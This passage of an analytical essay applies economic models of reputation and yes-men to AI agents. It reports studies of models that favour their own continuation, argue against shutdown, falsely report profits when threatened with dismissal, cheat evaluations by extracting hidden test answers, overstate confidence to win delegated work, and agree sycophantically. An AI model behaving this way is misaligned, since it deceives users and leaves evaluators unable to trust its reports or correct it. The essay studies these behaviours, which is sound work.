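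Workers were right to expect a reward for agreeing. When they couldn't change their opinions, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of getting the 10-point reward by about 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for having the best score. This advantage fell to about 10 percentage points when workers could change their opinions. Managers evidently discounted agreement that might be insincere, but not completely. Of the 71 managers whose choices the researchers could classify, 20 rewarded only the best scores, 22 rewarded both scores and agreement, and 10 rewarded only agreement.

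This is evidence of ingratiation and favouritism, but it hardly supports either economic theory of yes-men. A worker's opinion of a reggae song is little evidence of their general knowledge, and the managers could see the scores. Managers also gained little from judging a worker's ability, because their pay was fixed and the experimenters formed new groups at random in every round. Robin and colleagues distinguish ingratiation from Prendergast's theory, in which workers distort information that affects the firm's profit. The results show that people reward agreement even where it is no evidence of competence, so a workplace full of yes-men is weak evidence of career concerns.

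Theories based on ability and on liking also suggest different remedies. Checking reports against the truth can make an adviser who wants to look able more honest, but it can't settle whether someone sincerely likes a painting. In the Lyon experiment, charging workers one point to change their opinion worked better. It raised the share who kept their original opinion from 37 to 64 per cent, although the prize for being chosen was five points. Paying managers according to their workers' scores made them give more weight to performance, but they still rewarded agreement, and workers adjusted their opinions as often as before.

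## Whether the models apply to an AI agent

The models in the earlier sections describe people who want to keep working and be paid. They apply to an AI agent only if four premises hold: the agent's future use depends on how competent it seems, its behaviour responds to that dependence, the evaluator cannot observe its ability directly, and the agent can influence what the evaluator observes instead. The second premise is the most doubtful.

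### Whether looking able brings more work

People already choose AI systems partly by reputation. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) observes that test scores and word of mouth separate leading models from lagging ones, which strongly affects how much people use them.

But an agent's record doesn't always determine whether people keep using it. A company may have a contract with one developer, a user may accept whatever system comes with their software, and a better model may replace the agent next month even if it has done good work. This weakens the incentive to build a reputation but doesn't remove it. In the two-period example, the worker chose effort of 0.45 because reputation always set the next wage. If reputation mattered only a quarter of the time, effort would fall to about 0.11.

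A more serious difficulty is that the developer collects the revenue. The developer therefore has career concerns in the ordinary sense and can act on them by training the agent to look competent, but this doesn't settle whether the agent itself has anything to gain.

### Three ways an agent could come to respond

Reputation theory assumes that an agent works out its best response to the incentives it faces, which a language model may not do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which proposes penalties for AI sellers in online markets, warns that a rule designed for a perfectly strategic seller may fail to influence one whose behaviour depends on how its prompt is worded.

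There is some evidence on the other side. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational, given their own estimates of their chances of success. But the prompt stated these payments, which makes them easier to take into account than the effect of today's work on a future user's opinion. An agent's objective, selection in training, or its inferences from context could lead it to respond to the prospect of future use.

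A designer could write future use into the agent's objective. Zhang and colleagues propose that an agent in a labour market should maximize

Σₜ δᵗ × [Σₖ pₖₜ(Zₖₜ) − cₜ],

where Zₖₜ is the value of what the agent produces in job k in period t, pₖₜ is the payment for it, cₜ is the cost of the agent's work, mainly computing, and δ is the discount factor. Reputation doesn't appear in the formula. It matters because clients offer better terms to an agent whose past results, reviews and test scores suggest high ability. Suppose extra checks cost 3 now and would raise the next period's payments by 5. With δ at 0.9, the later gain is worth 4.5, so the agent runs the checks. An agent whose objective ends with the current job skips them.

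An agent that chooses its actions by this objective has a stake, because its future use depends on its perceived competence and it takes that into account when choosing. Zhang and colleagues set out the problem they think such an agent should solve, but do not show that any existing agent solves it.

Selection pressure can produce the same behaviour in agents that have no stake in their reputation and never consider their future. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of two versions of the adviser from the last section. When the user suspects module A but the evidence points to B, one version names A and gets a reputation of 0.54, while the other names B and gets 0.46. If the developer keeps versions in proportion to these ratings in each round, the agreeable version makes up more than 80 per cent of the total after ten rounds. Training on human approval may work in a similar way,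 and users who drop agents that seem weak apply the same pressure.

Selection might also create an agent that does care about being used. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes several results of training that could look alike during training. An agent might want a high reward in the current training episode. It might want to be deployed, even if that meant less reward. Or it might have only rote habits, such as writing in the answer that a faulty test expects. Wanting to be deployed is the closest to a career concern, and it becomes one if the agent believes that looking competent will get it deployed. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce agents with either of the first two motives.

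An agent that wants only reward in the current episode resembles Holmström's worker in the last period before retirement, who makes no effort to build a reputation. A later user's opinion would matter to the agent only if the episode included that user's decision, or if the agent also responded to rewards beyond the episode. In a separate post, Redwood Research notes that people usually model reward-seeking systems as responding only to local incentives, and asks whether distant ones could influence them too.

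Finally, an agent may infer from its instructions that its future use is in question. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which one AI system might replace another that scored slightly worse. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Most models reversed their judgement in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, favouring whichever system they were playing. The rate was 61 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

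However, the prompt assigned these roles, so the models may simply have been playing them. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 70 to 38 per cent when it reasoned at length instead of briefly. That drop is easier to explain as a shallow habit of taking the assigned side than as a calculated effort to stay in use, because more reasoning should have helped such an effort.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, came closer to a career concern by telling an agent managing a company's accounts that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal. All four models they tested reported the profitable years correctly. In the third year of losses, each reported a false profit in two to four of its five runs. But the threat was present in both profitable and loss-making years, and the models also had information that their work might go unmonitored, so comparing the years doesn't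 isolate the threat's effect.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) objects that researchers design tests of this kind to provoke rare behaviour, and that resisting shutdown can be a side effect of pursuing an ordinary goal. The first point is a good reason not to treat the rates as forecasts of everyday behaviour. The second is a weaker objection to applying the models, because most people also want their next job as a means to something else. An agent told to keep a billing program running for a year has a reason to stay in use for that year, whether or not it values being used.

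Context therefore gives an agent a stake if the agent chooses differently because its future use is in question, though the stake may last only as long as the instructions do. An experimenter can test for a stake by changing only what the agent learns about its future. If it learns that nobody who chooses the next agent will see today's result, an agent with a stake should stop trying to look competent, whereas an agent with a fixed habit would continue until further training removed the habit. The test isn't conclusive, because training can also create a habit that certain words in a prompt trigger.

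### How well an evaluator can know a frozen model

A developer can freeze a model, copy it and test it a thousand times before anyone hires it, which no employer can do with a manager. If the belief about the model's ability starts with a variance of 1 and each test adds independent noise with a variance of 1, then after a thousand tests the next result gets a weight of only 0.1 per cent in the updated belief. Career concerns would then have almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

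This argument is flawed because tests share errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that test scores are often only weakly related to performance on real work. Suppose the test suite differs from a user's own jobs in a way that adds the same error, also with a variance of 1, to every result. Repeating the tests doesn't average this error out. After a thousand tests, the variance of the user's belief about the agent's ability is still about 0.5, and the user gives the first real job a weight of 33 per cent.

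Ability is largely fixed within a version of a model, so the user eventually learns about it, and any effort to impress should fade, as it does for the worker of fixed ability in Holmström's model. An update then makes the user unsure again, which rarely happens in human careers. In the standard example, the user gives the tenth result a weight of 9 per cent. If an update just before that result adds 0.5 to the variance of the user's belief, the weight rises to about 38 per cent. An agent with a stake would therefore have most reason to impress users just after each release.

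### When the evaluator can't subtract the distortion

An AI agent's work also leaves better records than a manager's. An evaluator may be able to read every command the agent ran and repeat the job from the beginning. This seems to leave little room for signal jamming, but only if someone reads the records. Zhang and colleagues note that much of an agent's work, such as changes to background files, is effectively invisible to the client.

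Even an expert evaluator who finds the manipulation may not be able to correct for it. Holmström's evaluator is never systematically fooled, because it knows how much effort to expect and subtracts that amount from output. METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI systems, had trouble making such a correction when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

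METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning text, but its estimate still depended on how it scored these attempts.

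| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting the attempts as failures gives the model no credit for tasks that it might have solved by permitted means. Counting them as successes treats cheating as if it were skill at the task. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication,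 but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

METR didn't take the highest figure at face value, so it wasn't fooled in that sense. But Holmström's evaluator also loses no information, because it subtracts exactly the right amount. An evaluator can't correct in this way for cheating that occurs on only some tasks. Such cheating acts like additional noise, so a careful evaluator has to put less weight on the result and remains less certain of the model's ability.

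Experience with a model's habits would help its evaluators. But employers and workers in the laboratory labour market described earlier needed practice before they understood each other, and a developer may replace a model before its evaluators have had that practice.

The METR case is evidence that the measurement was distorted, but not that the model wanted to be used in the future. Training that rewarded passing tests could have produced the same cheating in a model with no interest in what happened afterwards. METR focused on what the model could do and did not set out to establish its motives, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. An agent would need to do this to act on an interest in its future use, but so would an agent that only wanted to pass the test.

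### Many copies with one reputation

A human worker has one career and does one job at a time. An AI model can do thousands of jobs at once, and users will judge all its copies by the same record. How this affects incentives depends on whose future work each copy takes into account.

Suppose n copies each do a job in the first period of the two-period example, with independent luck, and users judge them by their average result. An extra unit of effort by one copy raises the average by 1/n and the shared reputation by 1/(n + 1). With 100 copies, a copy that cares only about its own next job leaves the others to maintain the reputation and chooses effort of 0.9/101, or about 0.009, compared with 0.45 for a single worker. A copy that counts the future earnings of all 100 gains a hundred times as much from the same effort and chooses 0.89. A copy that cares only about its own next job also chooses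 0.89 if it expects every other copy to make the same choice it does, which is reasonable among identical models in identical positions.

Developers may be able to influence which of these an agent resembles. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to identify with one thing, such as a single running instance, the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the whole model family. Although the training data contained no preferences or actions, the models became more protective of the thing they identified with and mostly less protective of the others, so their resistance to change shifted without rising overall. Migliarini and colleagues likewise found that models defended their position less when the prompt presented the replacement as a continuation of themselves. An agent that identifies with its model family could have a stake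 that outlasts any single version.

The assumption of independent luck is also too strong. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, as the able managers did in Scharfstein and Stein's model, so a hundred matching answers may be little better evidence than one. A user who treats the answers as independent will become too sure of the AI model's ability.

### What the agent knows about itself

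In Holmström's models, the agent knows no more about its ability than the evaluator does. Zhang and colleagues assume that an AI agent will generally know more, because it can run private experiments on itself as well as consult its public record. They call the agent's resulting belief about its ability "self-esteem". If they are right, the relevant models would be those in which good critics give honest reviews and promising managers contradict the leader.

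Current evidence supports this only in part. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its success rate on coding tasks, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, in the worst case among agents judging their own finished work, a Gemini model predicted success 77 per cent of the time and succeeded 22 per cent of the time. An evaluator with a long record of checked results could easily know such an agent's average ability better than the agent does.

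Overconfidence should make an agent less conservative. An agent that wrongly believes it is talented will volunteer for projects that reveal ability, as managers who know they are talented do. But many of the larger models in the contract experiment also seemed averse to risk. After some failures they accepted far fewer contracts, although their stated confidence had fallen only slightly. Risk aversion makes an agent more conservative, so the two tendencies oppose each other, and we can't tell from theory alone which would be stronger.

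### Wages and lifetimes that designers supply

An AI agent has no wage to spend and no retirement date, both of which help determine effort in Holmström's model. An agent that places no value on later periods has a discount factor of zero, so it makes no effort to build a reputation, even if its future use depends closely on its results.

Designers can give an AI agent equivalents of a worker's wage, dislike of tiring work, and concern for the future. Zhang and colleagues' objective uses payments for jobs, the cost of computing, and a discount factor. These choices can also change the agent's incentive to work. If clients pay by the amount of text the agent processes, longer answers bring in more money, so the agent has a reason to do too much visible work instead of too little.

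Training can lead a model to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained this way that argued against being shut down or replaced, citing its accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished tasks. This is not a career concern, because it doesn't link survival to looking competent. An agent would also have to believe that good results keep it running. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a narrower link of this kind, in which an agent's stated confidence determines whether the user relies on it.

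### An agent that can shed its record

An AI agent, or whoever controls it, may be able to abandon a damaged identity and return under a new one, whereas a manager who fails badly keeps the same name and history. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts work. In each period, the agent can either serve its clients honestly for a fee or take part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

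Their baseline figures, multiplied by 100, show how this can go wrong. The most trusted agent handles work worth 100 per period, and one with a new identity handles work worth 1. The honest fee is 6 per cent of the work's value, a cheating agent can keep 70 per cent, and returning to the market costs 5. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and one more period of honest service hardly changes an agent's reputation.

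| Work entrusted to the agent | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 65.5 |

The agent with the modest reputation stays honest, while the most trusted one cheats. A better reputation gives the agent more to take as well as more to lose. Under these assumptions, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever the share the agent can take exceeds the fee divided by (1 − δ), which is 60 per cent here. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.95, that threshold rises to 120 per cent, and the agent stays honest at every level of reputation. Gatta and colleagues also find that an agent generally has less reason to cheat if it would then lose its whole record than if it could keep part of it.

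Gatta and colleagues' predictions about effort differ from Holmström's. In their model, effort among agents that stay honest falls as the reputation score rises, whereas in Holmström's the score makes no difference. Effort also rises with the length of the record, whereas Holmström's worker makes less effort as the evaluator becomes certain of the worker's ability. This is because a longer record in Gatta and colleagues' model brings in more work but never makes the next review count for less. That may describe a rating site that gives new reviews a fixed weight, but it doesn't describe an evaluator who uses Bayes' rule to judge an AI model that doesn't change. The paper contains no data on how real agents behave.

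The theft in this model concerns honesty, but being able to take a new identity easily would also change the predictions about ability. An agent that can always return as an unknown with a reputation of 50 per cent is protected from failure like Holmström's insured manager, so it has the same reason to gamble. Users who understand this will trust unknown agents less. If 40 failed agents, each with a true reputation of 25 per cent, return for every 100 genuine newcomers, the reputation of an unknown agent falls to 43 per cent, and users trust the genuine newcomers less than they should.

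## Overstated confidence when an AI agent's future work depends on trust

Users often ask an agent how likely it is to succeed before they give it a job. An agent that wants the work has a reason to exaggerate its competence. *The Confidence Game*, a preprint from October 2026, models this situation and tests a language model in it. The agent earns a fee each time a user delegates a task, whether or not the work succeeds. The user learns how well the agent does only by delegating.

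### The user's choice and the agent's two reputations

In the version used for the experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. Users who do the task themselves always succeed, but the effort takes 0.5 off their payoff. Delegating carries a fee of 0.1. Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, which has an 85 per cent chance of succeeding at an easy task and a 15 per cent chance at a hard one. Only the agent knows which kind a task is, and it reports a confidence of either 85 or 15 per cent. The user does best to delegate when the chance of success is above 60 per cent, so if the agent were honest, they would delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones themselves.

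The user is unsure of two lasting qualities of the agent, its ability and its honesty. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a weak one finds 20 per cent easy. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most fees over two rounds. The agent therefore has separate reputations for ability and honesty. If it admits that a task is hard, it may look more honest but will look less able.

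### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the user takes every report as honest. The user then assumes that a task is easy when the agent claims 85 per cent, and blames bad luck if the agent fails, since 15 per cent of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task can claim 85 per cent, collect the fee and lose no trust when it fails. The claim also makes the agent look able, because able agents have more easy tasks. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in either round.

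In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation to protect, so it claims 85 per cent on every task if the claim can win it the job. The user expects this and must judge whether enough of the claims are true. Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be able or weak, and equally likely to be honest or strategic. Half of all tasks are easy, and another quarter are hard tasks on which a strategic agent claims 85 per cent anyway. Two-thirds of the high claims are then true, and the agent succeeds on about 62 per cent of the tasks it claims are easy, which is just enough for the user to delegate. A user who put the chance of honesty below about 44 per cent would reject every claim.

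In the first round, a strategic agent has to weigh the present fee against the next one. Let δ be the weight it puts on the present round and 1 − δ the weight on the next. If strategic agents always bluffed, the same user would stop trusting the agent after a failure, so an agent that bluffed on a hard task would keep its next job only 15 per cent of the time. By admitting the difficulty it would keep the next job for certain, because only honest agents would ever make such an admission. The agent therefore bluffs if

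δ × 0.1 + (1 − δ) × 0.15 × 0.1 > (1 − δ) × 0.1,

which is true when δ is above about 0.46.

Strategic agents that care more about the next round still bluff sometimes. If they stopped, admitting that a task was hard would no longer distinguish honest agents from strategic ones, and the user would mainly take it as a sign of low ability. In this example's equilibrium, strategic agents bluff on about 65 per cent of hard tasks. At that rate, the user is indifferent between rehiring and not rehiring an agent that admitted a task was hard, and rehires it just often enough that the agent gains nothing by bluffing more or less.

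A better reputation can lead to more bluffing. A user who starts out thinking that the agent is honest and that it is able, and is 90 per cent sure of each, will still think it 75 per cent likely to be honest after a failed claim, and will delegate again. A strategic agent with a reputation this robust risks nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future. *The Confidence Game* calls a reputation fragile if the user's trust would survive a success but not a failure.

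The theory also allows for underclaiming, but only in unusual conditions. Strategic agents would have to gain by calling easy tasks hard, which requires a user who prefers to delegate after hearing that a task is hard. Honest agents always report easy tasks as easy, so this preference makes sense only if the user thinks most agents are strategic. Even then, strategic agents would also overclaim on some of their hard tasks.

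### Why this agent is bold

Holmström's managers turned down projects that might have exposed a lack of talent, whereas this agent seeks work it will probably fail at. They differ mainly because a manager earns the same salary with or without the project, while the agent is paid only if the user chooses it. Like the managers, the film critic who panned a film to avoid being tested had no fee to lose.

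Declining a project doesn't change the reputation of Holmström's manager, but in *The Confidence Game*, admitting that a task is hard makes an agent look less able, because weak agents face more hard tasks. In the example with even beliefs, the admission lowers the probability that the agent is able from 50 to 20 per cent. An agent that wanted to be hired again would therefore still have some reason to bluff, even if it were paid a flat retainer.

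In this model, though, agents that put more weight on the next round of work don't bluff more often, and they bluff less often when their reputation is fragile.

### A language model in the agent's place

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. They told the model the fee, the user's beliefs about it, the weight on each round and the model's true chance of success on the current task, so a false report couldn't result from the model misjudging its own ability. They tested 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and ability at each of four values of δ, with 20 trials of an easy task and 20 of a hard one in each case. Of the 4,000 trials, 3,999 produced a valid report.

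The model claimed high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks and on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The table compares its rate of bluffing on hard tasks with the rate the theory predicts.

| Agent's reputation | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, model's rate | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, predicted rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
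| Fragile, model's rate | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile, predicted rate | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Distrusted, model's rate | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The model bluffed less when the next round mattered more. Averaged over all 25 sets of beliefs, bluffing fell from 65 to 50 per cent as δ fell from 0.65 to 0.05. This is the study's best evidence that the model took its future work into account, because only the weights on the two rounds changed in this comparison.

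The model also held back when its reputation was robust, although it had nothing to lose by bluffing. It had to predict its payoff from each report, and its answers implied that the user would accept a high claim only 68 per cent of the time, even when the user was certain to accept it. With a robust reputation and a hard task, it expected less than half of a next-round fee that it was sure to receive. When it predicted a higher payoff from one report than the other, it chose that report 95 per cent of the time, so its excessive pessimism about the user helps explain why it held back.

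The bottom row is harder to explain by incentives. It covers users so distrustful that, if strategic agents always bluffed, they would not delegate whatever the agent claimed. The model bluffed less than that, so a user who knew how often it bluffed would have delegated in roughly half of these cases, and some of the bluffs could have won work. Others may have come from the role that the prompt assigned.

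That role is the experiment's main limitation. The prompt described the model as a strategic agent whose report need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximize its payoff. The results show how the model behaves when given a stake, but not whether it would pursue future work without being told to. The user was also a formula rather than a person, and the second round never took place.

The rate of bluffing also depended on the prompt's wording. It ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions, and the headline figure is the lowest of the five. When the prompt asked only for a report, the model responded to δ but hardly at all to the user's belief in its honesty. When the prompt also asked it to predict the user's decision, the pattern reversed. The 56 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often the model would bluff in other settings. The study also covers only one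 model, and its authors used generative AI to help write the proofs, which they say they reviewed.

### Confidence on real questions

In a second experiment, gpt-oss-120b answered multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers asked each question both plainly and as part of the first round of the game, and collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

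| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.9 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but higher stated confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest came from lower accuracy, and the researchers couldn't establish why the game made the model worse at mathematics. They tried shortening the prompt, removing the limit on output length and dropping the instruction to reason, but accuracy still fell each time.

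The model's reports became less informative in the game, which is stronger evidence of distortion. It claimed complete certainty in 56 per cent of its answers, and its confidence differed only half as much between right and wrong answers as it did under the other prompt. But comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of future work, because the game prompt also introduced a fee for the present task and told the model that it was strategic.

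### What bluffing costs the user

The researchers estimate that the model's bluffing in the first experiment would eliminate 68 per cent of the gains from delegation for a user who believes every report. These gains are the difference between what a user earns with an honest agent and with no agent. If half of all tasks are easy, a user working alone earns 0.5 per task. With an honest agent, they earn 0.75 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, or 0.625 on average, a gain of 0.125.

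If every agent is strategic and bluffs on 56 per cent of hard tasks, the user earns an average of 0.05 instead of 0.5 each time they believe a bluff. Their overall average falls to 0.499 per task, slightly less than they would earn without an agent.

Knowing how often the agent bluffs hardly helps this user. Of every 100 tasks, the agent claims that 78 are easy, and 50 of those claims are true. The agent would succeed on just under 60 per cent of the 78, so a wary user refuses them all and earns 0.5. Because the user can't tell an honest claim from a bluff, they give up the good jobs along with the bad ones.

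Across the whole experiment, users cannot recover 71 per cent of the estimated loss, however wary they are. A user who knows the agent's habits can recover the other 29 per cent by refusing to delegate when too many claims are false. The unrecoverable share rises from 59 per cent when users put the chance that the agent is honest at 10 per cent to 95 per cent when they put it at 90 per cent. With that much trust, accepting high claims is usually still the best policy, so knowing about the bluffs seldom changes what the user does.

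The 68 per cent figure depends on behaviour that the researchers assumed rather than measured. They assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs, and that weak agents bluff as often as the able agent in the experiment. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when they told it that it was weak. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too high.

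More capable agents would reduce the loss but not remove it. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would lose 562 per cent of the potential gain when all were weak and 36 per cent when all were able. This user would do better without an agent unless at least 64 per cent of agents were able.

### A simulated job market for AI agents

The prompt in *The Confidence Game* states the value of future work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a richer simulation, in which agents learn over many rounds how the market rewards them. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Nobody can observe skill directly, but everyone can see a rating based on past performance.

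A platform chooses among the bids by a score proportional to

(rating)^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ price)^0.4,

with some random variation. An agent with a rating of 0.6 has to bid about 35 per cent less than a rival with a rating of 0.8 to get the same score. Ratings gradually discount old results, so recent work continues to matter, as it does in Holmström's model of changing ability. In most of the experiments, clients paid a flat fee, and a good result benefited the agent only by raising its rating for later jobs.

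Chiu and colleagues ran eight language models against two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs on offer in each. The model with the largest market share, 15 per cent, was gpt-oss-120b, which also bluffed in *The Confidence Game*. It succeeded mainly by bidding low, and its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget. A good rating evidently wasn't enough to win much work in this market. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained more than gpt-oss-120b and earned a slightly better rating, but won only 11 per cent of the market. A fixed strategy of bidding on the best-paid jobs earned almost the same rating as Gemini and won 5 per cent.

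The researchers also compared flat fees with pay proportional to the quality of the work. In their robustness tests, performance pay raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Agents also trained more on average, though this effect varied with the rating system. Reputation alone seems to have given these agents too little reason to improve their skills. This result fits the view of Gibbons and Murphy, who expected employers to add bonuses when career concerns provide too little incentive.

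Some agents did plan for future work. In one test, the researchers prompted agents built on GPT-5 to consider their skills, rivals and long-term plans. These agents trained in 9 per cent of rounds in normal times and 25 per cent during simulated recessions, when few jobs were available and budgets fell to $1. They gave up little income by training then, but had reason to train only if they expected to find work later. In a separate comparison, agents with these prompts won 14.3 per cent of the market, compared with 9.7 per cent for agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

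The simulation can't show whether the agents would overstate their confidence, because they never tell clients how likely they are to succeed. In the main experiments, the quality of their work depends on their skill and not on a hidden choice of effort, so the signal jamming in Holmström's model can't occur. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that agents might try to manipulate their reputations, but don't study this in depth.

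### Overconfidence without a stake

A model may also overstate its confidence because developers and test designers have rewarded guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10 per cent sure of an answer should still write it down, since a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns nothing. Most tests of language models use the same scoring, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

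This is selection pressure, since developers choose training methods and models partly by test scores and so tend to keep the ones that guess. Some false statements arise earlier, without any reward for looking competent, when a model first learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should give false answers to at least 20 per cent of questions about birthdays.

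The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

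The researchers then tested a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if the two responses disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, with GPT-5's dropping from 49 to 42 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the improvement.

The result changed when the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and declining loses none, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 75 per cent with a penalty of 3. With the rule stated, checking for disagreement raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty,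 the models used the check to choose the better of their two answers instead of declining.

Without that check, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so telling a model the penalty for an error wasn't enough to make it suitably cautious. Overconfidence that persists when honesty would score higher fits a trained habit or poor self-knowledge better than a strategy for winning work. In *The Confidence Game*, gpt-oss-120b was already overconfident by 0.096 when the prompt mentioned no fee and no future user. Kalai and colleagues' theory could explain that much overconfidence, but not why it doubled when the same model answered the same questions in the game.

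## Sycophancy and conformity in AI systems and their causes

A model can look more competent than it is by overstating its confidence or by agreeing with the user. Sycophancy closely resembles the yes-man effect, but a model could become sycophantic without any concern for its reputation. If people prefer agreeable answers, training on their approval may teach the model to agree out of habit. Sycophancy is a career concern only when the model agrees strategically, because it expects agreement to make it look able or to bring the user back.

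LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a distinction that researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy draw between numerical and verbal sycophancy. In numerical sycophancy, a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. Verbal sycophancy consists of flattery and reassurance, which can leave the answer's content unchanged. For example, a model that calls a user's sales forecast brilliant and then corrects it is only verbally sycophantic. The yes-man models predict numerical sycophancy.

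### How to tell a habit from a strategy

In the earlier example, the user is 80 per cent sure that the fault in the billing program is in module A, but the adviser's own evidence points to module B. The adviser should still think A more likely if the user is an expert with sound reasons, but should favour B if the user is a novice with a baseless hunch. The table shows what different advisers would say under the reputation model from the section on yes-men.

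| Adviser | Novice who never checks | Novice who always checks | Expert who never checks | Expert who always checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only to be right | B | B | A | A |
| Has a stake in looking able | A | B | A | A |
| Has a habit of agreeing | A | A | A | A |

Every adviser tells the expert A, so agreement with a well-informed user is no evidence of sycophancy. Agreement with a novice who never checks is sycophantic, but the cause could be habit or strategy. An experimenter therefore can't tell the two apart just by stating a belief in the prompt and watching the answer move towards it. A better test uses a confident novice who is certain to check. An adviser with a stake says B, because this user will soon discover that A was probably wrong, while an adviser with a habit of agreeing still says A.

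An adviser that agrees out of habit is responding to how often people checked answers during training, whereas one that agrees as a strategy is responding to how likely they are to check now. In the earlier example of a user who was 60 per cent sure of A for sound reasons, agreeing improved the adviser's expected reputation unless the chance of a check was above 44 per cent. If the people who rated answers in training checked only 10 per cent of them, the agreeable version of the adviser would have had an average reputation of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the honest one. Training would have kept the agreeable version, which would go on agreeing even with users who check everything.

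But training can also produce a more selective habit. If the training prompts showed which raters would check the model's answers, the model could learn to agree only with the other raters, and this habit would look like strategy. Experimenters should therefore announce the check in a way the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

A model that responds to checking doesn't necessarily have a stake in future work, since a model that optimizes only for a good rating on its present answer would respond the same way. The earlier test for a stake can separate these explanations. If the experimenter tells the model that the user will switch to another system tomorrow whatever happens, only a model that optimizes for the rating still has a reason to agree.

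### What users reward

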